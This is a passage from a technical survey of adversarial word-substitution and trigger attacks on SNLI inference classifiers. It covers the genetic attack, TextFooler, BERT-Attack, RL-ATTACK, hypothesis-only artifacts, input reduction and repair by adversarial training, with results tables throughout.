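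Zhang and colleagues describe the shortlist as the only difference between the versions, but the white-box version also omits insertions and deletions, so the comparison is nearly but not fully controlled.

The three attacks targeted BiDAF, an LSTM model with attention between the two sentences, which reached 81.1% accuracy on SNLI. Each attack could run the model up to 6,000 times for each of 500 test pairs that BiDAF had labelled correctly. Perplexity measures how improbable the edited text is under GPT-2, so lower is better. Volunteers ranked the attacks' outputs by fluency, with 1 for the most fluent.

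| Attack | Success rate | Model runs | Proposals accepted | Perplexity | Average fluency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genetic attack | 76.8% | 972 | – | 834 | 1.93 |
| sampler without gradients | 86.6% | 682 | 9.7% | 359 | 1.80 |
| sampler with gradients | 88.6% | 525 | 13.3% | 332 | 2.03 |

The gradient raises the success rate by two points, or ten pairs out of 500, which is about the size of the sampling error. It more clearly reduces model runs, by 23% to 525. At 30 runs per proposal, that is about 17 proposals, each with one backward pass. If the count leaves out backward passes, adding two runs for each brings the total to about 560 and the saving down to 18%. On film reviews, which are much longer, the gradient reduced runs by 45%.

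The gradient version has the lowest GPT-2 perplexity, but volunteers gave it the worst average rank for fluency, possibly because the gradient biases the shortlist towards words that read badly. However, the ranks come from only 20 examples and are close together.

The sampler's lead over the genetic attack is less informative. Yoo and colleagues object that only the genetic attack is subject to a constraint on meaning. In one pair, the premise describes men on a beach with refuse carts in front of them, and the hypothesis is "empty trash cans are sitting on a beach". Both versions of the sampler replaced "empty" with "the", and the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". The new answer is arguably right, since the premise puts the carts on the beach but doesn't specify whether they are empty.

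This objection applies equally to both versions of the sampler, so it does not explain the difference between them. Yoo and colleagues also tried to replicate the sampler's results and failed, which is a more general worry.

### The genetic attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack, which maintains a population of 60 edited hypotheses. To make an edit, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in a table of word vectors. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and replaces the word with the one that most raises the probability of the target label.

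Each new generation keeps the best hypothesis from the last one. To fill the rest, the attack randomly draws pairs of parents, favoring those closer to the target label. Each child takes each word at random from one of its two parents and then receives one more edit. With four candidates per edit, a generation takes up to about 240 model runs, and the attack allows 20 generations.

On SNLI, Alzantot and colleagues attacked a simple network that adds up word vectors and has 83% accuracy. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 correctly labelled pairs and changed 23% of the hypothesis words on average. It could change at most a quarter of the words and had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, so an answer of "neutral" counted as a failure. In one success, the attack replaced "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The premise describes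 a runner striving for the finish line, so most readers would still call the pair an entailment, but the model answered "contradiction".

Alzantot and colleagues found that making the same edits greedily, without a population, never succeeded on SNLI within the limit. But when Yoo and colleagues gave every search the same HowNet replacements against BERT, a beam search of width four matched the genetic algorithm with far fewer queries. It succeeded on 89.2% of SNLI pairs with 97 queries, compared with 89.0% with 477 for the genetic algorithm.

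### Ranking the words first

TextFooler and BERT-Attack save runs by deciding which words matter before they try any replacements. TextFooler deletes each word $w$ in turn and measures how far the gold label's probability falls:

$$I(w) = p_\theta(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x \setminus w)$$

If deleting a word changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's importance score. It then goes through the words from most to least important and tests every replacement for each that passes its filters. If any replacements change the answer, it keeps the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the gold label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

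BERT-Attack masks each word instead of deleting it and compares the scores before the softmax. It leaves the word in place when it uses its second BERT to generate replacements. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat", where "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were masked. One pass through the second BERT gives candidates for every position, and the attack stops at the first candidate that changes the answer. This probably helps explain why it needs only 16 queries on an SNLI hypothesis, while TextFooler needs 60.

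Ranking the words in an eight-word hypothesis takes about eight runs of the model, half of BERT-Attack's total. One forward and one backward pass could replace them, and Jin and colleagues call the choice of important words trivial for an attacker who has gradients. Yoo and Qi made this change to TextFooler in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), ranking words by the size of the gradient. The time to attack 1,000 film reviews fell from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. On SNLI, the change would save a much smaller share of the work, equivalent to about five of TextFooler's 60 runs.

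The evidence on whether the order in which words are replaced matters looks contradictory. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random, BERT kept 59.2% accuracy on SNLI instead of 4.0%. Yoo and colleagues found that a random order did almost as well as ranking by deletion. The table gives their success rates against BERT on SNLI for three sources of replacements, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

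| Order of the words | HowNet | WordNet | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| by effect of deletion | 84.8% (47) | 46.7% (30) | 18.5% (22) |
| by size of gradient | 68.4% (25) | 46.9% (10) | 18.8% (5) |
| random | 82.6% (30) | 46.2% (11) | 18.3% (5) |
| none: greedy search over all words | 87.3% (77) | 49.6% (19) | 19.8% (7) |

The likely explanation is the number of edits each search could make. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed, so editing an unimportant word used up part of that limit. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole sentence, so trying words in a poor order mainly adds edits.

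The last row matters most for SNLI. With WordNet or word vectors, testing every allowed swap takes fewer queries than ranking the words by deletion, and it succeeds more often. The filters leave so few swaps that the ranking takes more queries than it saves. For the same reason, using a gradient saves few queries here.

The looser settings of TextFooler and BERT-Attack widen the search but also allow more edits that change the meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attack methods on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks analysed did not preserve the meaning. The study did not cover SNLI, where the true label is easier to change.

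### Learning the edits in advance

The attacks above start afresh on every pair. *RL-ATTACK* instead trains an attacker against one particular model. The attacker is a BERT that predicts masked words, with all but 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights frozen. In training, it replaces tokens at random positions, and the attacked model's probabilities determine the reward:

$$r = p_\theta(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x')$$

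If $A_\phi$ gives the attacker's word probabilities and $S$ is the set of edited positions, training moves the attacker's weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$r \sum_{j \in S} \nabla_\phi \log A_\phi(x'_j \mid x)$$

Swaps that sharply reduce the gold label's probability become more likely. The attacker computes the gradient through its own weights and uses only the outputs of the attacked model.

To attack a new pair, RL-ATTACK ranks the hypothesis tokens by the effect of removing them, takes the top three and tries up to 40 candidates for each until the answer changes. These are the results against BERT on SNLI:

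| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 |
| same attacker, untrained | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 |
| TextFooler | 4.00% | 60 | 0.45 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.73% | 16 | 0.40 |

Li and colleagues reported 7.4% for BERT-Attack, not 5.73%. The comparison with the untrained attacker is the most useful because the two attackers differ only in training. Training lowers the model's accuracy by another 3.7 points and reduces the number of queries by five, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from BERT's suggestions and the attacker's freedom to use them.

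The 13 queries do not include those used for training. *RL-ATTACK* treats the training queries as a minor concern because training can use a model that runs offline with little compute. But a tester who can run the attacked classifier offline usually has its weights and can therefore compute its gradients.

RL-ATTACK's reward can include a similarity term, but the term has zero weight for the SNLI attacker. RL-ATTACK reportedly changes 5.1% of the tokens, which is less than one word in an eight-word hypothesis, so the percentage is probably calculated over the unchanged premise as well. If the similarity score is too, RL-ATTACK's 0.65 is not comparable with the older attacks' 0.45 and 0.40, which are calculated over the hypothesis alone.

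RL-ATTACK has no grammaticality constraint. In a MultiNLI example, it replaced the full stop after "those people" with the letter "g", and BERT's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral". A reader would take "peopleg" for a typo, so BERT's new answer is a real error. Other edits may change the correct label, and the reward does not discourage them. *RL-ATTACK* reports no human labels for its edited pairs.

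### When only the label is visible

All these searches need probabilities to measure partial progress. If a system returns only a label, an edit that lowers the gold label's probability from 95% to 55% looks the same as one that has no effect.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight label-only attacks against BERT on SNLI, allowing each 100 queries per pair. Success rates ranged from 22.1% to 25.8%. The paper's own attack, the best of the eight by 0.3 points, looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction from changing. It keeps a candidate set fixed, blanks out other words at random and counts how often the label stays the same. It then replaces the words in the set it finds with near neighbours from a table of word vectors.

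More queries appear to make up for much of the missing information. *RL-ATTACK* lists four label-only attacks, each with a budget of 1,000 queries, that left BERT with 1.30% accuracy on SNLI. These attacks may restrict edits less than Liang and colleagues do, so the query budget may not explain the whole difference.

An attacker who can only query the target model can also build edits on a substitute model. Jin and colleagues tested BERT on SNLI pairs that TextFooler had edited to fool ESIM. BERT still labelled 59.3% correctly, so about four in ten transferred without any queries to BERT during the search. TextFooler did not use ESIM's gradients, but an attacker who owns the substitute could use them.

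### When the gradient pays

For a single SNLI pair, using the gradient gives a tester little advantage. Query-only attacks fool a BERT model in 13 to 60 runs, and checking a HotFlip shortlist of 50 candidates takes about as many. The gradient becomes more useful as the text gets longer or the filters get looser, because the number of possible swaps grows while one backward pass still covers every position.

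Gradients also help when several words have to change together. A greedy search fixes one swap before trying the next. TextGrad, by Hou and colleagues, selects positions and words together. It beat greedy search on MultiNLI but takes hundreds of backward passes per pair. In tests by Yoo and colleagues on SNLI, widening the greedy search to a beam of eight gained at most three points, so few SNLI pairs seem to need a more elaborate search.

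Gradients are most useful for finding triggers, where one edit has to work on many pairs. Testing each of 30,000 words on 1,000 pairs takes 30 million model runs. One update of the gradient search on the same pairs takes 1,000 forward and backward passes plus 40,000 test runs, roughly 700 times less computation. Random search narrows this advantage for single words on entailment pairs, where many words work, but not for longer triggers on contradiction pairs. The attacker needs white-box access only to the models used in the search. Triggers that Wallace and colleagues built on two models also worked on a third, whose gradients they never computed.

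## Tracing a successful attack to its cause

A successful attack shows which edit changes the model's answer, but not why. When "nobody" changes the prediction from entailment to contradiction, the model may have learned from its training data to associate the word with contradiction, or it may make errors on any unusual text. To show that the model relies on the word, a tester has to find a pattern in the training data that would explain the error, then show that the model responds to that pattern.

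### What the hypothesis gives away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used word counts to infer the habits of the annotators who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. For entailment, annotators replaced "guitar" with "instrument" and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral pairs, they added a purpose or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is frequent in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample caption described two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was that there are animals outdoors.

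Length gives something away too. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

The hypothesis-only test measures how much the hypotheses alone reveal about the labels. The tester deletes the premise from every training and test pair, trains a new model from scratch on the hypotheses, and compares its accuracy with that of always predicting the most common label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that this task is ill-defined, because a hypothesis has no correct label without a premise. Accuracy well above the baseline means that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels.

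Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a classifier that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with InferSent, an LSTM model, and got 69.00% against 34.28%. A hypothesis-only BERT reached 70.10% in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019). Since BERT gains only three points over fastText, most of the information that hypotheses give about the label must come from word choice. MultiNLI hypotheses give away less, with fastText reaching 53.9% on texts of the same kinds as the training data. Researchers still use this test, for example with an ELECTRA model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts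 in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

None of these scores says what a model does when it has both sentences. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They then tested models trained on full pairs:

| Model | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
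| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |

They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop of more than 20 points supports this conclusion, although hard pairs may also be harder in other ways. But the last column is evidence against the stronger claim that the models ignore the premise. The hard pairs were chosen because fastText gets them wrong, so a model that only followed the same cues would score zero on them. These two models score about 70%.

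*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes a more direct check. It takes pairs that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly and edits the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer. The full models could use the new premise, even when the hypothesis contained a strong cue for the old label.

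A low hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a corpus is free of artifacts either. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F and neutral if it contained D. The code words reveal every label, but only to a model that sees both sentences.

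The real corpus contains a similar pattern. When Feng and colleagues gave the hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. Given "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training pairs had children smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis. A universal trigger search is poorly suited to finding such a pattern, because it looks for one word that works whatever the premise.

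### Scoring single words

To compare a trigger with the artifacts, a tester needs a number for how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $l$. Poliak and colleagues use the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, and Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}, \qquad \text{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

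The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so $p(l)$ is close to one third and both scores rank words the same way. A word unrelated to the labels has a $p(l \mid w)$ of one third and a PMI of zero, while a word that occurs with only one label has a $p(l \mid w)$ of 1 and a PMI of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for that label.

Both scores overrate rare words. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, gets the maximum, though this happens easily by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to the counts before they compute PMI. With 100 added for each label, that word's share of contradictions becomes 103 out of 303, or 34%. *Competency Problems* (2021) instead uses a z-statistic, which measures how far the share lies from one third relative to what chance would produce in $n$ occurrences:

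$$z = \frac{p(l \mid w) - \tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}$$

Here is the formula applied to some of the counts that Poliak and colleagues report:

| Word | Commonest label | Occurrences | Share with that label | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 108 | 0.88 | 12.1 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 | 1.00 | 10.2 |
| tall | neutral | 44 | 0.93 | 8.4 |
| instrument | entailment | 20 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
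| opposing | entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 3.2 |

"Opposing" has the same perfect share as "Nobody" but far less evidence behind it.

In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal report this same label share, $p(l \mid w)$, for their triggers. It is 0.96 for "nobody" with contradiction, and 0.47 for the random word "diners" with neutral, its most common label. The 0.47 may not reflect any association, because a word with no link to the labels that occurs five times has an average share of 0.56 for its most common label by chance alone. Verma and Agarwal don't say how often "diners" occurs. The gap between 0.96 and 0.47 therefore, if anything, understates the difference between the two words.

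### From trigger to artifact and back

Wallace and colleagues ranked all hypothesis words by smoothed PMI with each label and checked where their triggers ranked. They list ten triggers for each label the attack was meant to produce.

| Wanted label | Triggers near the top of the PMI ranking | The others |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | all ten above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" ranked first | none |
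| neutral | eight above the 98th | underpaid (75th), adoptive (27th) |
| entailment | five above the 95th, including "least" and "device" | calories (85th), abilities (69th), exert (60th), environments (31st), conspicuous (22nd) |

The gradient search used only the models' loss, not these counts, yet for contradiction and neutral it returned mostly the words that stand out in the counts. The match is much looser for entailment, where the attack also had little effect.

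Wallace and colleagues then put words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. The accuracy of decomposable attention on these pairs fell from about 89% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This is better evidence than the ranking, because the word counts predicted the errors in advance. The result for "tv" is stronger evidence than the result for "no", because "tv" can't be read as a denial of the hypothesis.

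*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input test shows that a cue exists, but not whether models use it. The way to find out is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. The experiment comes close to this by adding a trigger. The trigger also makes the sentence odd, but the random-word control allows for that.

*No More Distractions* (2024) tests how much the cue matters in ordinary sentences by collecting the SNLI test pairs that contain a biased word and splitting them by whether the gold label is the one the word usually appears with. If a model treats "cat" as a sign of contradiction, it should do worse on the pairs where the word appears in an entailed or neutral hypothesis.

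*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) conflicts with the trigger experiments by suggesting that give-away words in the hypothesis might not greatly affect a model. In its tests, InferSent predicted "contradiction" for 42% of hypotheses containing "Nobody" and 24% of those containing "sleeping". These figures are hard to believe. By the paper's own counts, every hypothesis with "Nobody" is a contradiction, so InferSent would have to get 58% of them wrong while labelling 84% of all SNLI pairs correctly. Perhaps the counts and the predictions come from different sets of pairs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the trigger experiments deserve more weight.

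### Why contradiction resists

Adding one word ruins accuracy on entailment pairs and greatly reduces it on neutral pairs, but lowers it by only 8 to 19 percentage points on contradiction pairs. There are two proposed explanations for this difference.

Verma and Agarwal argue that contradiction hypotheses contain words that strongly indicate their label, and that these words outweigh the trigger. They add up the frequencies of the five most indicative words for each label and get 312 for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. These totals equal the sums for the top five words in each of Poliak and colleagues' lists.

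Wallace and colleagues suspect that models lean towards "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats many words of the premise. SNLI does contain this artifact, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A trigger is the same for every pair, so it cannot raise the overlap with a particular premise. Few single words could signal entailment instead. In Poliak and colleagues' list, the most common word that gives away entailment, "instrument", occurs 20 times, while the most common for contradiction occurs 108 times.

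The predictions of decomposable attention fit this second account. Without a trigger, the model labels 5.10% of contradiction pairs "entailment", and adding "joyously" in front lowers the share to 0.03%. But the account doesn't explain why more contradiction pairs don't become "neutral", since many words produce that label. "Championship" changes 98% of entailment pairs to "neutral", while the best neutral triggers change only about a third of contradiction pairs. Neutral pairs are just as hard to change to "entailment", yet triggers still change them to "contradiction", so something else must make contradiction predictions hard to change.

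An "entailment" prediction doesn't require word overlap either. The nonsense strings that Lin and colleagues found share almost no words with any premise, yet transformers still classified them as entailed. But those strings replaced the whole hypothesis, whereas adding a single word leaves the original hypothesis and all its conflicts with the premise in place.

Strong give-away words may help models keep labelling contradictions correctly under attack, but they are too rare to be the only reason. Verma and Agarwal's totals must be based on counts from a small part of SNLI, probably the development set. They count "sleeping" 108 times, whereas Gururangan and colleagues found it in about 3% of contradiction hypotheses in the training set, which is more than 5,000 sentences. If the counts do come from the development set, which has roughly 3,300 pairs per label, the ten words in Poliak and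 colleagues' list for contradiction cover at most 12% of contradiction hypotheses. The corresponding lists cover about 5% of neutral hypotheses and 2% of entailed ones, so the labels rank in the order Verma and Agarwal give. But words present in at most 12% of contradiction hypotheses cannot explain why decomposable attention still labels at least 64% of contradiction pairs correctly with any of the listed triggers.

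Weaker cues spread over many more words may explain part of the difference. The rest may come from correct predictions, since a false hypothesis stays false with "joyously" in front of it. Sorting the contradiction pairs by a hypothesis-only model's confidence would separate these possibilities by showing whether the triggers succeed mainly where that confidence is low. Neither paper reports this test.

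### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

Triggers show what an extra word can do. Input reduction, which Wang and colleagues ran on their facade models, takes words away to see how little the model needs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced the method. They score the word at position $i$ much as TextFooler does, by how far the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$ falls without it, but they estimate the fall with the gradient:

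$$p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-i}) \;\approx\; e_i^\top \frac{\partial p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial e_i}$$

This score is the HotFlip estimate for replacing the word's embedding with a vector of zeros, applied to the probability and with the sign reversed. The procedure repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word, recomputing the gradient each time, as long as the model's answer stays the same. A beam search of width five helps find the shortest version.

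On SNLI, Feng and colleagues shortened the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They used BiMPM, an LSTM network that matches the two sentences against each other, and cut the average hypothesis from 7.5 words to 1.5. In one pair, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". BiMPM predicts "contradiction" with a probability of 0.977. It still predicts "contradiction" when the hypothesis is just "dancing", with a probability of 0.706, although the premise describes the couple dancing.

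Shortening the pairs lowered people's accuracy but not the model's. Crowdworkers labelled 76.4% of the original entailment pairs correctly but only 27.7% of the shortened ones. Their accuracy on contradictions fell less, from 76.2% to 60.6%, and on neutral pairs it hardly changed.

Some of these remnants can be traced directly to an artifact. "A man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping", which is high on every list of contradiction words. "Dancing", by contrast, is on none of the lists, and word overlap would favour "entailment". Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to overconfidence: the model never sees text without a right answer during training, so it doesn't learn to lower its confidence. The two causes can act together, with an artifact determining the label and overconfidence keeping its probability high. A tester should therefore look up each remaining word in the association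 scores before attributing the result to the data.

### Distinctions the model never learned

Artifacts are associations that a model should not have learned. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested instead for knowledge that a model lacks. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". The replacement words came from WordNet and from word lists for learners of English, and all of them occur in SNLI's training data. Three crowdworkers checked each pair. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions.

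| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI test set | One-word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| residual-stacked encoder (LSTMs without attention) | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations added) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

People find the new pairs easier than SNLI's own, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% against 87.7%.

Glockner and colleagues used neither gradients nor model outputs to choose the swaps. An ordinary gradient attack would probably miss these errors, because the swap changes the correct label and the model fails by keeping its answer. The gradient attack shows that the model gives too much weight to "nobody", while the swaps show that it gives too little weight to the difference between Mexico and Peru.

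ESIM's accuracy varies by topic, from 96.1% on colours to 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. The colour result is also relevant to why contradictions are hard to attack. A caption with "red" changed to "blue" overlaps almost completely with its premise and contains no obvious word that signals a contradiction, yet ESIM nearly always labels the pair correctly. This means ESIM can compare words across the two sentences when it has learned how those words differ.

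### Data, training objective or architecture

To separate a fault of the data from a fault of the architecture, a tester changes one and holds the other fixed. Glockner and colleagues' results allow both comparisons. First, the same ESIM, with its accuracy sorted by how many contradictions in the training set have the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the word pair | ESIM accuracy |
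|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

The architecture can evidently represent these distinctions but lacked training examples of them. Adding MultiNLI to the training data also raised ESIM's accuracy from 65.6% to 74.9%.

The model's design also matters when the training data is the same. Trained on SNLI alone, ESIM gets 25.4% of the country swaps right and the residual-stacked encoder gets 66.2%. KIM does better than ESIM because it has outside knowledge built in. Decomposable attention has trouble with words such as "Japan" and "China" because their GloVe vectors are close together and the model never adjusts them. Its accuracy is 46.2% on contradicting words with a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% on those above 0.9. The errors therefore come partly from missing training examples and partly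 from a design that needs an example of nearly every word pair.

The training objective is a third possible cause of a model's reliance on artifacts. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) isolated its effect in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, using a toy corpus where the premise and hypothesis are single letters and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. They appended the letter "c" to every entailed hypothesis in the training data. InferSent learned to look for the "c" and ignored the premise, so it scored 50% on test data without the "c", no better than guessing. The same network reached 100% when it was trained on the same biased data with a strong enough penalty for making the label predictable from the hypothesis.

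The architecture could therefore learn the real rule. However, a shortcut in the data fitted every training example, so training with ordinary cross-entropy did not push the network to learn anything more. Real artifacts are harder to separate from valid evidence, since "sleeping" is also a legitimate reason to answer "contradiction" when the premise describes somebody running.

To test whether a trigger such as "nobody" works because of its association with a label in the training data, one can retrain the same architecture on data in which the word occurs equally often with all three labels. If the trigger stops working, the association was the cause. Fine-tuning on a small balanced set is a version of this test that takes less compute.

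### What transfer adds

If a trigger built on one model also misleads another, the cause is probably something the two models share rather than a quirk of the first one's weights. The less they share, the stronger the evidence that transfer provides about the cause. Wallace and colleagues' held-out model was too closely related to the attacked ones to show whether the data or the architecture was responsible. Feng and colleagues took hypotheses shortened using BiMPM and tested them on a decomposable attention model, which gave the same answer 81.3% of the time on fifty hypotheses from each label. Those two networks differ in design, but both were trained on SNLI with GloVe vectors and a cross-entropy loss.

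Triggers found using ESIM also worked on ELECTRA, which has a different architecture and different embeddings. This is the best transfer evidence that SNLI itself is the cause, though the effect was weaker and the two models still share a training objective. The evidence would be stronger if the triggers failed on the same architecture trained on a corpus without the artifact. MultiNLI would be a poor choice of corpus because its contradictions also contain many negations.

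An attack's failure to transfer is weaker evidence about its cause than a successful transfer. "Whatsoever" did much less damage to decomposable attention than to ESIM, but this doesn't show that the association was absent from the data. Both networks trained on the same sentences, and ESIM may have learned more from a rare word.

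## Repairing the model and testing the repair

If a model errs because of its training data, the obvious repair is to change what it trains on. A robust model labels a pair correctly under every edit the attacker may make, so ideally training would minimise the loss on the worst of these edits. If $B(x)$ contains all permitted versions of a pair $x$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

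The inner maximum is hard to compute because an eight-word hypothesis in which every word has eight substitutes has $9^8$, or about 43 million, versions. An attack finds one bad version, whose loss may be lower than the true maximum. A certified bound is a number that the loss can't exceed, but it may be much higher than the true maximum.

### Fine-tuning on attacked examples

The repair that needs the least compute trains the model on a fixed set of edits found in advance, instead of searching during training for the edits that maximize the loss. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal took the small ELECTRA model that they had attacked with ESIM's triggers and trained it for one more epoch on 6,000 SNLI training pairs. They left half of these pairs unchanged and put triggers in front of the hypotheses in the other half.

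| Gold label | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | With triggers, before | With triggers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.23% | 88.92% | 25.78% | 90.13% |
| neutral | 86.70% | 84.81% | 25.76% | 87.53% |
| contradiction | 91.06% | 91.16% | 83.63% | 91.96% |

This method, called inoculation by fine-tuning, also serves as a diagnosis:

| Result of the fine-tuning | Likely cause |
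|---|---|
| accuracy on attacked pairs catches up, and ordinary accuracy stays high | the original training data lacked such examples |
| accuracy on attacked pairs hardly changes | the model's design keeps it from learning them |
| ordinary accuracy falls | the model has overfitted to the attacked pairs |

The top row shows ELECTRA's result. Training on about 1% as many pairs as in the original training set closed the gap, with a loss of less than two points on any label. The architecture could evidently handle the triggers once it had been trained on them.

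ELECTRA may have learned to ignore a few words at the start of a hypothesis, or it may have learned a new artifact, if "nobody" appeared only in front of entailed hypotheses in the extra data. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers as uniformly distributed, which could mean that each trigger appears equally often with every label, or only that every label has the same number of triggers. After fine-tuning, accuracy is slightly higher with triggers than without them on all three labels, as expected if the model had learned a new artifact, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Testing the model with "nobody" in front of neutral and contradiction hypotheses would distinguish the two explanations.

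Even training the model to ignore "nobody" is questionable, because the word reverses the meaning of a normal sentence. The extra data presumably labels strings such as "nobody a woman makes a purchase" as entailed. A tester should therefore check that the repaired model still predicts "contradiction" when the premise describes somebody buying food and the hypothesis is "Nobody is buying food".

The high accuracy on triggered pairs doesn't show resistance to other triggers either. The test used triggers from the same search on ESIM, whereas an attacker would run a new search on the repaired ELECTRA. This may well succeed, since even random search found several effective triggers for an ESIM model. Verma and Agarwal report no new search, and they don't repeat their random-word test, which had lowered ELECTRA's accuracy on entailment pairs by 19 points. Repeating it would have shown whether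 the repair extends beyond the trained words.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model repeatedly as its weights change, so the model can't learn to resist the attacks just by memorising a list of examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared several sources of training examples for their character-level news classifier, then attacked each resulting model with HotFlip.

| Examples added during training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
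|---|---|---|
| none | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| random character changes, from a query-only attack | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| texts with gradient-directed noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| texts with character changes chosen by HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random changes barely helps, because the model already handles most of them well. The embedding noise follows the gradient, but the resulting vectors don't correspond to any character. HotFlip's examples work best and even reduce errors on unaltered texts.

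The attack still succeeds on more than two thirds of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing. To save time in training, they computed one gradient per text and made all the highest-scoring changes at once, up to 20% of the characters. The test attack used a beam search, which computes new gradients during the search. A word-level SNLI model poses a further problem because changing a word can change the correct label, which changing a character in a news item rarely does.

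Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples improve ordinary accuracy on SNLI. They generated 250 examples, mixed them into training sets of different sizes and trained models from scratch.

| Original training pairs | No added examples | From the genetic attack | From the sampler with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| 30,000 | 65.8% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
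| 100,000 | 73.0% | 73.6% | 73.5% |

Adding the gradient-guided examples raises accuracy by about a point with the smaller training sets and half a point with the largest, where the genetic attack's examples do equally well. Zhang and colleagues tested robustness only on film reviews, so these gains are not evidence of it. On the film reviews, retraining left the gradient-guided sampler's success rate almost unchanged, at 100.0% compared with 99.9% before, while the genetic attack's rate dropped from 98.7% to 92.4%. Some of the SNLI examples probably also taught the model a wrong label, since the sampler's edits include changing "near his mouth" to "near his home".

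Training against stronger attacks makes a model more robust, but the trade-off is larger. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on film-review sentences from SST-2, generating attacks during training. The TextGrad attack took five steps per example in training and 20 in testing, with up to ten restarts.

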